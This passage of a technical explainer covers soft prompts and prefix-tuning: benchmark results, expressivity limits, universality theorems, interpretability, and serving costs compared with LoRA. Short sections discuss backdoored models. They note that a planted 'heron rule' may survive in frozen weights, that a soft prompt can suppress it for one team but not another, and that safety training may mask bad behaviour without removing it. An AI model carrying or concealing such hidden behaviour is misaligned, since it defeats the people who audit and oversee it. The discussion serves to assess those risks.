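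Li and Liang also tested prefix-tuning on summarisation, which was harder. They used XSUM, a set of 225,000 BBC articles paired with very short summaries, to adapt BART. BART has one stack of layers for reading and another for writing, and each gets a prefix. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order.

| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
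|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 37.25 |
| Prefix-tuning | 2% | 36.05 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.1% | 35.05 |

Using twenty times as many parameters closed less than half of the gap with full fine-tuning. Li and Liang list a prefix length of 100 for XSUM, although performance peaked at 200 in their comparison of lengths. They suggest that prefixes fell behind because XSUM has more training examples and much longer inputs than the table datasets, and because summarising may be more complex. When trained on news and tested on sport, however, the prefix scored higher than full fine-tuning, at 31.51 against 30.26.

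### What the extra layers add

Li and Liang also trained vectors at the input layer only, which amounts to prompt tuning. On E2E, this scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, compared with 69.7 for the full prefix. Learned activations placed between the table and the answer, where they can't affect how the model processes the table, scored 67.9 at best.

In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2, a prefix can do anything that a soft prompt of the same length can. The keys and values at a soft prompt's positions don't depend on the input that follows, so copying them into a prefix would give identical outputs. A soft prompt can't reproduce most prefixes, because they contain keys and values that no input vectors would produce. The 7.5-point gap between the full prefix and the best input-only result may not come from this difference alone, since training can also miss good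 soft prompts, as it did in Hu, Meinel and Yang's experiments.

### Close relatives at the input layer

*WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) adapts an idea from image recognition, where other researchers had made a photograph classifier recognise handwritten digits by surrounding each digit with a learned border. WARP puts learned vectors before, between and after the input sentences and has a frozen RoBERTa-large predict a masked token. It also learns one vector per class, in place of answer words such as "good", and picks the class whose vector best matches the model's output at the masked position. With 20 prompt vectors and three classes, WARP trains $23\times1{,}024=23{,}552$ parameters.

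WARP scored 81.6 on the GLUE test set, ahead of every other entry with fewer than 25 million trained parameters. That comparison favors WARP, because the adapters on the list used BERT, a weaker base model. On the development sets with RoBERTa, full fine-tuning averaged 88.9, adapters 88.3 and WARP 86.4, even though WARP started three small tasks from a prompt trained on a larger one. Without that head start WARP averaged 84.8, and with class vectors but no prompt it averaged 72.4, so the prompt clearly helped a lot. Input-only vectors can evidently work on a model with 355 million parameters. The same model got nothing useful from a soft prompt on BoolQ, but the tasks and training differ too much to tell why the vectors worked here.

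*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced *P-tuning*, which mixes learned vectors with the words of the input. To ask a model like GPT-2 where Dante was born, P-tuning gives it three learned vectors, the word "Dante" and three more learned vectors, and the model then predicts the answer. P-tuning generates the vectors with a small recurrent network instead of training them directly, and discards the network after training, much as Li and Liang discard theirs. On a collection of such factual questions, the 11-billion-parameter MegatronLM answered 23.1% correctly with hand-written prompts and 64.2% with P-tuning.

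The model was frozen in that experiment, but for SuperGLUE the same paper trained the vectors together with all of the model's weights. So a system described as using "P-tuning" may have a modified base model, and anyone who wants to know whether a planted behaviour could have survived has to check whether the weights were trained.

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, started from fill-in-the-blank sentences and turned the words into adjustable vectors, which they call "soft words". The prompt "performed until his death in" suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt, and adjusting the vectors for "performed" and "his" can make them less specific. In an optional version, a small learned correction $\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$ is added to what the frozen model computes for word $i$ at every layer $\ell$, whereas prefix-tuning replaces the computed values altogether.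 Several prompts $t$ then share the decision about an answer $y$ for a subject $x$ and a relation $r$ such as date of death, with learned weights:

$$p(y\mid x,r)=\sum_{t}p(t\mid r)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid t,x)$$

Learning only the weights raised BERT-large's accuracy on one set of facts from 39.4% to 40.0%, learning only the vectors raised it to 50.7%, and learning both raised it to 51.0%. Adding corrections at every layer usually helped slightly more, but it substantially hurt results on RoBERTa. Both this paper and the P-tuning paper conclude that language models hold more factual knowledge than earlier prompts had revealed. The gains could also come from the vectors learning which answers are common in the training data. Qin and Eisner tested this with a split in which no answer occurred in both training and test data, and soft prompts still helped somewhat.

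### P-tuning v2

Liu and colleagues proposed P-tuning v2 to remedy the failures of input-only prompts. Despite its name, the method is close to prefix-tuning. They trained vectors in every layer and a new classification head, a small final component that turns the model's output into a label.

On BoolQ, RoBERTa-large now reached 84.8%, about two points short of full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, its F1 rose from 12.0 with an input-only prompt to 94.4, compared with 94.6 for full fine-tuning. The new head doesn't explain the improvement, since RoBERTa-large with vectors in every layer and ordinary answer words scored 84.6% on BoolQ.

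Another experiment varied which layers of BERT-large received vectors. For a given number of layers, adding vectors to the upper layers always worked better than adding them to the lower ones, and on one inference task the top eight of 24 layers did nearly as well as all of them. This supports the explanation that input-only prompts work less well because they are far from the prediction. The paper's claim that its method matches fine-tuning "universally" is too strong, since BERT-large reached an F1 of 86.0 on SQuAD, five points below full fine-tuning.

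### Names that don't match the methods

Papers name and describe these methods inconsistently. Liu and colleagues use "prompt tuning" for a whole class of methods in the P-tuning v2 paper. *Customising General Large Language Models for Specialised Emotion Recognition Tasks* (2023) treats "P-Tuning" and "Prompt Tuning" as the same method, and *PTP* (2023) describes Li and Liang's method as if it added vectors only at the input. The table follows the papers that introduced each method.

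| Name | Where the learned vectors sit | What else receives training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | input layer, before the text | nothing |
| WARP | input layer, around the text | one vector per class |
| P-tuning | input layer, among the words | a network discarded later; in some experiments, the whole model |
| Soft words | input layer, in a fill-in-the-blank sentence; optional corrections at every layer | weights for combining prompts |
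| Prefix-tuning | every layer, before the text | a network discarded later |
| P-tuning v2 | every layer, before the text | a classification head; sometimes a network discarded later |

In work on reasoning models, "prefix" can also mean ordinary text. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) covers methods that train on the first few tokens of a model's answers. It also covers Prefix-Tuning+, a 2025 variant of prefix-tuning that learns vectors but moves them outside attention. Inside attention, the weights sum to one, so a prefix that receives more weight leaves less for the input.

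### Trained caches for long documents

While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. This store, the *KV cache*, grows with the length of the text. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replace the document's cache with a much smaller one that they train in advance and can reuse for every question. This is a simplified form of prefix-tuning, with one prefix per document or collection instead of one per task.

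Training the cache to predict the document word by word produced near-perfect recitation but poor answers to other questions. The team therefore had the model hold short conversations with itself about chunks of the document. It then trained the cache $Z$ so that the model with the cache would give the same next-token probabilities as the model with the relevant chunk $\tilde{c}$ in front of it:

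$$\min_Z\sum_{(x,\tilde{c})}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathcal{F}(\cdot\mid\tilde{c}\oplus x_{<i})\;\Big\|\;\mathcal{F}_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a conversation, $\oplus$ joins two texts and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Only $Z$ receives training.

Eyuboglu and colleagues chose better starting values, so they didn't need the network that Li and Liang discarded after training. On questions about fictional patient records, accuracy was 29.9% when the cache started from random numbers, 51.3% when it started from the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3% when it started from those of the document's opening.

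Across the benchmarks, the trained caches matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. They also let a model use texts too long for it to read at once. A Llama model that can take in 128,000 tokens learned to translate from Kalamang, a language with few written resources, using a cache trained on a 484,000-token textbook. It did as well as when it read a hand-picked 60,000-token version. Training each cache for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about half an hour on eight H100 processors, so the method only makes sense for documents that people will ask many questions about.

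Eyuboglu and colleagues also joined separately trained caches for pairs of company reports, and the model predicted reference answers to questions about both companies better than with one cache alone. But separately trained prefixes like these can interfere badly with one another when many are loaded, even if each works alone. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) trained 20 caches separately on 20 patient records. The model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly with only the relevant cache loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, below the 37.5% it scored with no records at all. When all 20 caches were available during training and other patients' caches were mixed into a quarter of the examples, accuracy with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8%.

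How far a document can be compressed depends on its contents. With caches a hundred times smaller than the patient records, the model scored 77.3%, compared with 87.4% when it had the relevant record in full. For financial reports full of tables, the same compression reduced the share of exact answers from 66.8% to 23.0%.

### Learned prompts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a model on mathematics by rewarding each correct final answer. A known side effect is that the model's solutions become more alike, so it may get better on average while solving a narrower range of problems over many attempts. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, try to avoid this by freezing the model and training a pool of soft prompts that lead it to different kinds of solution. Despite the phrase "prefix-tuned priors" in the title, the method is prompt tuning,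 because the vectors are only at the input layer.

In the main experiments each problem goes to two prompts. One starts from a written instruction to set up variables and equations, the other from an instruction to split the problem into cases. For a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and a prompt number $z$, the reward is

$$R(x,y)+\beta\log q_\phi(z\mid x,y)$$

$R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, with $\beta=0.01$, uses a small classifier $q_\phi$ that predicts which prompt led to the solution. A prompt gets a higher reward when the classifier can identify its solutions, which discourages the two prompts from becoming copies of each other.

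The clearest success was with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The untouched model solved 52.0% of them at least once in four attempts. Prompts trained for correctness alone raised this to 57.6%, and adding the extra term raised it to 69.2%, the same as reinforcement learning on all of the model's weights. The average attempt was still less accurate with these prompts, at 50.5% against 59.8% for training all the weights. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra term raised the score by less than a point, to 67.2%, while training all the weights reached 74.2%.

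The paper's claim of consistent improvement doesn't hold for every row of its results. With a different training algorithm, the extra term lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on AMC, another competition set, from 69.1% to 65.0%. According to the text, prompts trained for correctness alone raised a smaller model's AMC score from 46.0% to 69.2%, but the results table lists the original model at 68.2%, which makes the gain one point instead of 23. The saving in computation is more substantial. Xu and colleagues report that training the prompts took between a third and a sixth of the GPU time needed to train all the weights.

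## What a soft prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

Learned vectors can match full fine-tuning, but they sometimes fail badly. Poor training explains many of the failures, but some tasks may be impossible however good the training is, because the vectors act on the model only through its frozen attention heads. A few lines of algebra show what a prefix does to one head.

### The effect on one attention head

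Take a head that is processing one token of a message. The token's query has a score $s_j$ with each token of the message, and those tokens have values $v_j$. A prefix adds positions with scores $r_i$ and values $p_i$. Write $S=\sum_j e^{s_j}$ and $R=\sum_i e^{r_i}$. The softmax divides each exponential by the total, $S+R$, so the head's output is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j+\sum_i e^{r_i}p_i}{S+R}=\frac{S}{S+R}\cdot\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{S}+\frac{R}{S+R}\cdot\frac{\sum_i e^{r_i}p_i}{R}$$

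The fraction $\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j/S$ is the output $h$ that the head would have produced without the prefix. The last fraction, $\Delta h$, is a weighted average of the prefix's own values. If $\lambda=R/(S+R)$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, then

$$h_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,h+\lambda\,\Delta h$$

This result comes from He, Ma and colleagues (2021). *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* uses it to show that a prefix works much like an adapter, with the number of prefix vectors corresponding to the size of the adapter's narrow middle layer. Unlike a prefix, which acts only inside attention, an adapter can also sit after the feed-forward network.

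For example, suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one token and 0.2 to another. A prefix with $\lambda=0.5$ takes half of the attention and leaves the two tokens with 0.4 and 0.1, so the ratio between them is still 4 to 1. If the tokens' values are 10 and 0, the output without the prefix is 8. With a prefix whose value is 2, the output becomes $0.5\times8+0.5\times2=5$.

The share $\lambda$ depends on the query, so it differs from token to token. It tends to fall as the message gets longer. If every position had the same score, 20 prefix vectors would take 25% of the attention in front of a 60-token message but only 1% in front of a 1,980-token message. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also describes this dilution. Training can counteract it by finding prefix keys that get high scores.

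### Skills that a prefix can and cannot teach

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) conclude from the same algebra that a prefix can't change the relative attention a head gives to the tokens of the message (*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*). If a head in the spam filter gives "prize" twice as much attention as "meeting", it will still do so whatever prefix is added. A prefix of one vector can only move the head's output towards one fixed value, and a prefix of $n$ vectors can only move it towards a mixture of $n$ fixed values. Full fine-tuning has neither restriction, because it can change the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values.

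Petrov and colleagues confirmed this on the first layer of Meta's LLaMA. They also found that trained prefixes made little use of the mixture, with the model splitting its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. They suspect that two requirements conflict, since each of their prefix vectors must produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that sets the direction of the change. Li and Liang's version uses separate numbers for the keys and values, so this conflict should be weaker there.

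To test how the restriction affects learning, the team trained very small transformers on number puzzles. One model with a single layer and a single attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of the sequences entirely right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix achieved 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and it still did so with the prefix.

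A second model, with one layer and four heads, learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. The input didn't specify the task, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and that the prefix shifts the result so that the feed-forward network selects one. To support this, they plotted the layer's outputs and found a separate cluster for each prefix. Without a prefix, the outputs didn't show which answer the model would give.

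They then trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks and trained 12-vector prefixes for two new ones. A prefix reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which combines two skills the model already had. A prefix reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

In a four-layer model with the same pre-training, LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%. So the task isn't inherently hard, and the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters. The team applied LoRA only to the feed-forward networks and left every attention matrix unchanged, so the prefix's inability to change those matrices can't fully explain its failure. The prefix may have been unable to change what the feed-forward networks compute, or training may have missed a prefix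 that would have worked.

### Deeper layers

The formula for a single head is exact, but it compares two outputs for the same input, which is straightforward only in the first layer. The prefix alters the vectors that every later layer receives, so attention in those layers can change.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's original output at position $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention that the prefix takes there, and let $\mu$ be the prefix's value. The second layer then receives $(1-\alpha_i)t_i+\alpha_i\mu$. If $H$ combines that layer's query and key matrices, the score of position $j$ for position $i$ is, up to a constant factor,

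$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j$$

The final term is the original score, scaled down. The term with $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ can raise the score of certain tokens for every other token in the message. A prefix in the first layer can therefore raise the score of "meeting" above that of "prize" in the second layer. Unlike full fine-tuning, it can't change $H$, which determines how well any pair of tokens match. Real models also have feed-forward networks between the attention layers, which can turn a simple shift into a complicated change.

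*PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' finding, because a prefix always takes attention away from the message, and in deeper layers it can also change how the remaining attention is distributed. In the same experiments, the prefixes performed badly despite these changes, so altering attention isn't enough to learn a task.

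The analysis also assumes that the content of the message can't affect the prefix's keys and values. This holds in a decoder-only model if the soft prompt comes before the message, but not if it comes after, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. In T5, it shouldn't hold beyond the first layer either, because the prompt can attend to the message.

### Prompts that can produce any function

A different line of work proves that prompts can make some frozen transformers do almost anything. The simplest case, from the same 2023 paper, is a model that reads one token and writes one, using a vocabulary of three tokens. The soft prompt $(2/3,\,3/3,\,1/3)$ can serve as a table of answers: for token 1 write token 2, for token 2 write token 3, and for token 3 write token 1. Petrov and colleagues construct weights that look up the right entry, so one learned vector can specify any of the 27 possible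 mappings from input token to output token, whereas a single hard token could select only three.

In real models, varying a single soft-prompt vector can also produce more continuations than varying a single token. Trying each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different continuations, while varying one learned vector gave at least 46,812.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) extend the table to sequences of vectors. They prove that for any permitted error, there is a single transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class to within that error, given a suitable prompt for each function. The functions must be Lipschitz, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions.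 The transformer has all of them built in, and the prompt is an index that selects one.

The number of functions grows very fast as the rounding step shrinks. For a single token with two coordinates between 0 and 1, rounding to steps of 0.5 leaves four possible inputs and $4^4=256$ functions. Halving the step leaves 16 inputs and $16^{16}$ functions, about 18 billion billion.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) gives a construction that does without the built-in table. It uses one attention head and inputs on the surface of a sphere. Each prefix vector holds a point on the sphere, which serves as its key, and the target function's value at that point. The head gives the most attention to the points nearest the input and averages their values. With enough points, and attention that falls off steeply enough with distance, this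 average can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. A function of a whole sequence of $T$ tokens takes $T+2$ layers, whereas the table of Wang and colleagues needed a depth that grew exponentially.

In the head formula, this construction sets $\lambda$ to almost 1. Its frozen weights make the head give almost no attention to the message's own tokens, so the output is almost entirely $\Delta h$. The rule that a prefix can't change the relative attention among those tokens still holds, but it has little effect on the output here.

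The proof requires a very long prefix to guarantee success. For an error of $\epsilon$ on a sphere of dimension $m$, the number of vectors grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. At $m=8$, the smallest dimension that the theorem covers, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by about $10^{114}$. A far shorter prefix may be enough, since Petrov and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports that one earlier construction would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorise two small examples.

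The obvious objection to these theorems is that they rely on specially built weights, which Petrov and colleagues consider very unlikely to result from pre-training on real data. Hsu and Lai (2026) weaken this objection in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, where they prove a similar result for one attention layer with random weights. They solve a system of linear equations to find a soft prompt that makes the layer average known values, weighted by distance, as in the sphere construction. Their method also involves a trade-off between the size of the prompt's numbers, the prompt's length and the layer's width.

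*In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* treats prompts as programs that a fixed transformer runs. It proves that prompts for simple programs can make the same transformer run those programs in combination.

### Why the limits and the theorems are both true

The theorems for a single attention head cover one token at a time. With suitable weights and enough vectors, $\Delta h$ can be almost any function of the token the head is processing. The rest of the message affects the head's output only through $h$ and $\lambda$, and the frozen weights determine what $h$ contains.

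Suppose two messages have the same length and end in the same word, and a first-layer head outputs $h_1$ at that word in one message and $h_2$ in the other. The word's query is the same in both, so $\Delta h$ is the same too, and any prefix moves both outputs towards the same point. No prefix of any length can swap the outputs, because that point would have to lie on the line through $h_1$ and $h_2$, both beyond $h_2$ to turn $h_1$ into $h_2$ and beyond $h_1$ to turn $h_2$ into $h_1$.

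Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a complete layer, including its feed-forward network. Under some assumptions about the weights, they construct small datasets, whose inputs share a token, that the layer can't memorise with a prompt of any length. In a more general single-layer setting, they show that memorising $n$ examples requires at least a constant multiple of $n$ parameters with prompt tuning, and at most a constant multiple of $n$ with LoRA. This doesn't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters, since both could need about the same number.

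They also give conditions under which prompt tuning on a deeper transformer can memorise only invertible functions, which never give two inputs the same output. This limit does not rule out a spam filter, even though a filter gives thousands of messages the same label. In these proofs, memorising means reproducing an exact output vector, and a filter needs only to make the right word more probable than the wrong one.

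For functions of whole sequences, the universality proofs by Wang and colleagues and by Petrov and colleagues also rely on weights designed to make combining the tokens convenient. A real model combines them however it learned to during pre-training. Petrov and colleagues therefore suggest that prompts work in practice by changing how the model processes individual tokens, while its existing attention patterns mix them. This fits the puzzles, in which a prefix could select and combine existing skills but failed at counting. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, and nobody has established which functions a real pre-trained transformer can approximate with a prefix. The models in the puzzles were also tiny, whereas a large model has so many skills to combine that few useful tasks may be entirely new to it.

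### When a prompt gives the best possible predictions

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) ask when a prompted model can predict as well as any predictor could. They treat pre-training as training on many tasks. In this view, a sufficiently trained model starts each new text with many possible tasks and narrows them down as it processes the text. A prompt gives the model evidence about the task before the text begins.

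They tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible predictions exactly. A one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, learned to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The ideal prediction after $k$ heads in $n$ flips is $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

Genewein and colleagues then tuned both networks for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The ideal predictor for this coin always gives 0.2. A hard prompt of six flips can't quite achieve that. One head and five tails lead to a prediction of 0.25, six tails lead to 0.125, and both predictions keep shifting as new flips arrive. A soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance on both networks, which no hard prompt did in a search of every six-flip sequence. In theory, a long enough hard prompt would also work, because the task was among those in pre-training.

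In a harder task, each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. The ideal predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, moves to 0.2 or 0.8 after a few flips and stays there. The table compares this predictor with the ideal predictor from pre-training, which is shown without a prompt and with a balanced hard prompt.

| Flips so far | Best prediction | No prompt | Prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails |
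|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tails | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 10 tails | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Without a prompt, the predictor commits quickly but then goes too far. The balanced prompt prevents it from going too far but makes the predictor slow to commit. No hard prompt solves both problems, because flips can only produce a belief with one peak, and this task requires a belief with two.

The theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, since they aren't possible sequences of flips. In the experiment, soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't reach the optimum with either 6 or 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached it, as did LoRA on the transformer. Falling short of the optimum is still a much milder failure than scoring 0% at sorting.

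The team also tuned soft prompts for untrained networks. A soft prompt brought the untrained transformer close to the best predictions on the two-coin task, though performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used in tuning. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. The transformer result agrees with the theorem of Hsu and Lai, and means that a soft prompt can do more than bring out what a model learned in training. Genewein and colleagues caution that large language models may not behave like ideal predictors, because their data, size and training are all limited.

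### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

One can read the words in a hard prompt, even if they are gibberish together. To interpret soft prompts in a similar way, Lester and colleagues found the five vocabulary entries closest to each learned vector. These neighbours were often related, for example "Technology", "technologies" and "technological", or "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors didn't have such neighbours. The task's answer words also appeared among the neighbours, even when the prompt hadn't been initialised with them. But the nearest words made little sense when read in order across a whole prompt.

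A soft prompt's nearest words can also be misleading. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that for any text of a given length, even a description of a different task, there is a soft prompt whose nearest words are exactly that text and which performs a chosen task almost as well as the best soft prompt. This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest word, so training can choose among them. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, cite that work as showing that nearest words are often uninformative and sometimes contradict the task.

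Another approach is to have the model put the soft prompt into words. InSPEcT, a method from 2024, takes the model's activations for the soft prompt at one layer and copies them into another while the model answers a request to describe a task. The result depends heavily on the choice of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 possible layer pairs, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most produce nonsense.

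They instead made 5,500 small classification datasets, each with five related labels, and trained a 20-vector soft prompt on each. They then used LoRA to train a second copy of the Llama model as a translator that turns each soft prompt into its list of labels. For a prompt trained to sort sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translator listed all five instruments but also added a harp, a cello and a banjo. On datasets it hadn't seen, it recovered 80% of the labels on average. InSPEcT recovered none, although the team could optimise its choice of layers on only part of the data.

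Soft prompts for more varied tasks were harder to translate. A second translator was trained on 539 tasks, including summarising and translation, with the tasks' written instructions as the target. Its descriptions overlapped only modestly with the real instructions, scoring 0.24 on ROUGE-L against 0.14 for InSPEcT. When Kongsomjit and colleagues used the descriptions as hard prompts, they kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average, so the translator captures some of what makes the soft prompts work but misses most of it.

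For anyone inspecting a stranger's soft prompt, the translator's training target is a greater concern than the score. Nobody knows the true meaning of a soft prompt, so the translator was trained to produce the official description of the task. If a prompt also does something besides its official task, the translator has not been trained to mention it.

### What this implies for hidden behaviour

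Prompt tuning adds a signal to a fixed network and erases nothing from its weights. In their 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prompts mostly bring out skills a model already has, and carefully chosen prompts can still make a model misbehave, then safety training has probably masked the bad behaviour without removing it.

A prefix can suppress a skill that is still in the model's weights. In the sorting experiment, the prefix trained for descending order never produced a correct descending sequence, but it reduced accuracy on ascending order from 91% to 0%. Full fine-tuning for descending order had the same effect on ascending order. However, removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, while fine-tuning overwrites the original weights.

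By the same reasoning, a soft prompt for the spam filter might happen to stop the heron rule from taking effect. This is an inference from the theory and toy models, since Petrov and colleagues didn't plant any backdoors. Even if one team's prompt did suppress the rule, the rule would remain in the shared weights, and another team's prompt might not suppress it.

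## Serving many tasks from one frozen model: soft prompts compared with LoRA

The supplier's spam filter, complaints sorter and summariser each have their own soft prompt, but all three run on the same frozen weights. A server can therefore hold one copy of the model in memory and answer requests for the different tasks together.

### One batch for several tasks

Suppose three requests arrive at once: a 60-token message for the spam filter, a 45-token letter for the complaints sorter and a 300-token report for the summariser. Each request is labelled with its task. The server looks up that task's 20-vector soft prompt and places it in front of the text's embeddings. The inputs now have 80, 65 and 320 positions. The server pads the shorter ones to 320 and stacks all three into one batch.

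Each layer then multiplies the whole batch by the same weight matrices. Attention stays within a single request, so the spam filter's prompt can't influence the summary. Lester and colleagues call this mixed-task inference and count it among the main benefits of keeping the model frozen.

Batching saves time because the processor fetches the model's weights from memory once for many requests, rather than once for each. Requests for different fully fine-tuned models can't share a batch, since each model has its own weights. A company with 1,000 lightly used fine-tuned models would run many batches of one request, and it would also have to store all 1,000 models.

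### Storage for 1,000 tasks

One copy of T5-XXL takes about 42 GiB, so 1,000 fine-tuned copies would take 42,000 GiB, or roughly 41 TiB. A 100-vector soft prompt for the same model has 409,600 numbers, or 1.6 MB at four bytes each. A thousand such prompts take about 1.5 GiB, which brings the total with one frozen T5-XXL to 43.5 GiB.

LoRA files are larger than soft prompts but still tiny compared with a model. In the benchmark of Belanec and colleagues, LoRA adapts the key matrix, the value matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward network in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At rank 16 this takes 14,680,064 parameters, about 36 times as many as their 100-vector soft prompt. The table shows how much storage 1,000 tasks would need on that model, at four bytes per parameter.

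| Method | Storage per task | Total for 1,000 tasks, with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 32 GB | 32 TB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 59 MB | 91 GB |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | 1.6 MB | 34 GB |

LoRA already takes 99.7% less storage than full fine-tuning. Soft prompts take even less, which would matter to someone with a million tasks, but for a thousand tasks, either method's files fit on an ordinary disk.

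### The cost of a soft prompt at every request

A soft prompt makes every input longer. With 100 vectors in front of a 60-token message, the model processes 160 positions instead of 60. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 15 billion arithmetic operations per position, roughly two per weight, so the prompt adds about 1.5 trillion. The compute penalties that Belanec and colleagues publish imply a similar increase, some 1.6 trillion operations on top of the roughly 5 trillion that the model needed without the soft prompt.

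A server can avoid most of this work with a decoder-only model. The keys and values at the prompt's positions are the same for every message, so the server can compute them once and store them. Each later token still has 100 more positions to attend to, which takes about 52 million operations, or a third of a percent of the work for that token. This doesn't work for T5, because its prompt positions can attend to the message.

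Keeping the keys and values for 100 positions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in memory means storing 6.6 million numbers, or 13 MB at two bytes each, which is sixteen times the size of the prompt. The rank-16 LoRA file takes 29 MB at the same precision. The LoRA is therefore 36 times the size of the soft prompt on disk, but only a little over twice the size of the prompt's stored keys and values in a running server.

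The server also has to track which cached keys and values belong to which task. If it has processed a document without a soft prompt, the stored keys and values are wrong once a soft prompt comes before the document. LoRA has a version of the same problem, since it changes the keys and values that the model computes for a document. In *Inside a Fast-Moving Inference Engine*, Parekh describes adding learned prompts to vLLM, an open-source inference server, while he worked at IBM. His code therefore attached a prompt to each request by name. It kept recently used prompts in a fixed-size cache and dropped the least recently used one when the cache was full.

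Soft prompts also take up room in the model's context. Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepts 8,192 tokens, so 100 vectors use 1.2% of it. But if the vectors replace a hard prompt of 1,000 tokens, every request becomes 900 positions shorter. *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for adapting models, recommends soft prompts for this purpose. It advises trying a hard prompt first. If the model can already do the task, a soft prompt can do the same job in fewer tokens. If it can't, LoRA or another adapter is the better choice because it can change the model more. The sorting and counting experiments of Petrov and colleagues support this advice, since prefixes in them could select existing skills but failed to teach new ones.

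### LoRA with and without merging

LoRA can share a frozen model in the same way. If request $i$ belongs to task $t(i)$, an adapted matrix computes

$$h_i=W_0x_i+B_{t(i)}A_{t(i)}x_i$$

The matrix $W_0$ is the same for every request, so the server can multiply the whole batch by it at once. The correction differs from task to task but is small. For the rank-16 adapter above, all the corrections together take about 29 million operations per token, or 0.2% of the model's work.

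The delay can be longer than expected from this figure, because graphics processors handle many small, separate multiplications inefficiently. Two research systems from 2023 addressed this problem. Punica introduced a routine that performs the small multiplications for different adapters together. S-LoRA kept thousands of adapters in ordinary memory and moved only those needed for current requests to the graphics processor. In both systems the base model stays frozen and shared, as with soft prompts.

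Merging the adapter into the weights avoids the extra work, which suits a service with one busy task. But each merged model has its own full-sized matrices, which it cannot share in memory with other tasks, so a thousand merged models would again take 32 TB.

After merging, each adapted matrix is still the original plus a correction of rank 16 or less, and the other matrices don't change at all. In the set-up of Belanec and colleagues, a merged model would keep four of the seven large matrices in every layer unchanged. Every merged copy therefore inherits the base model's faults, except any that the correction happens to counteract.

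### Accuracy, memory and stability

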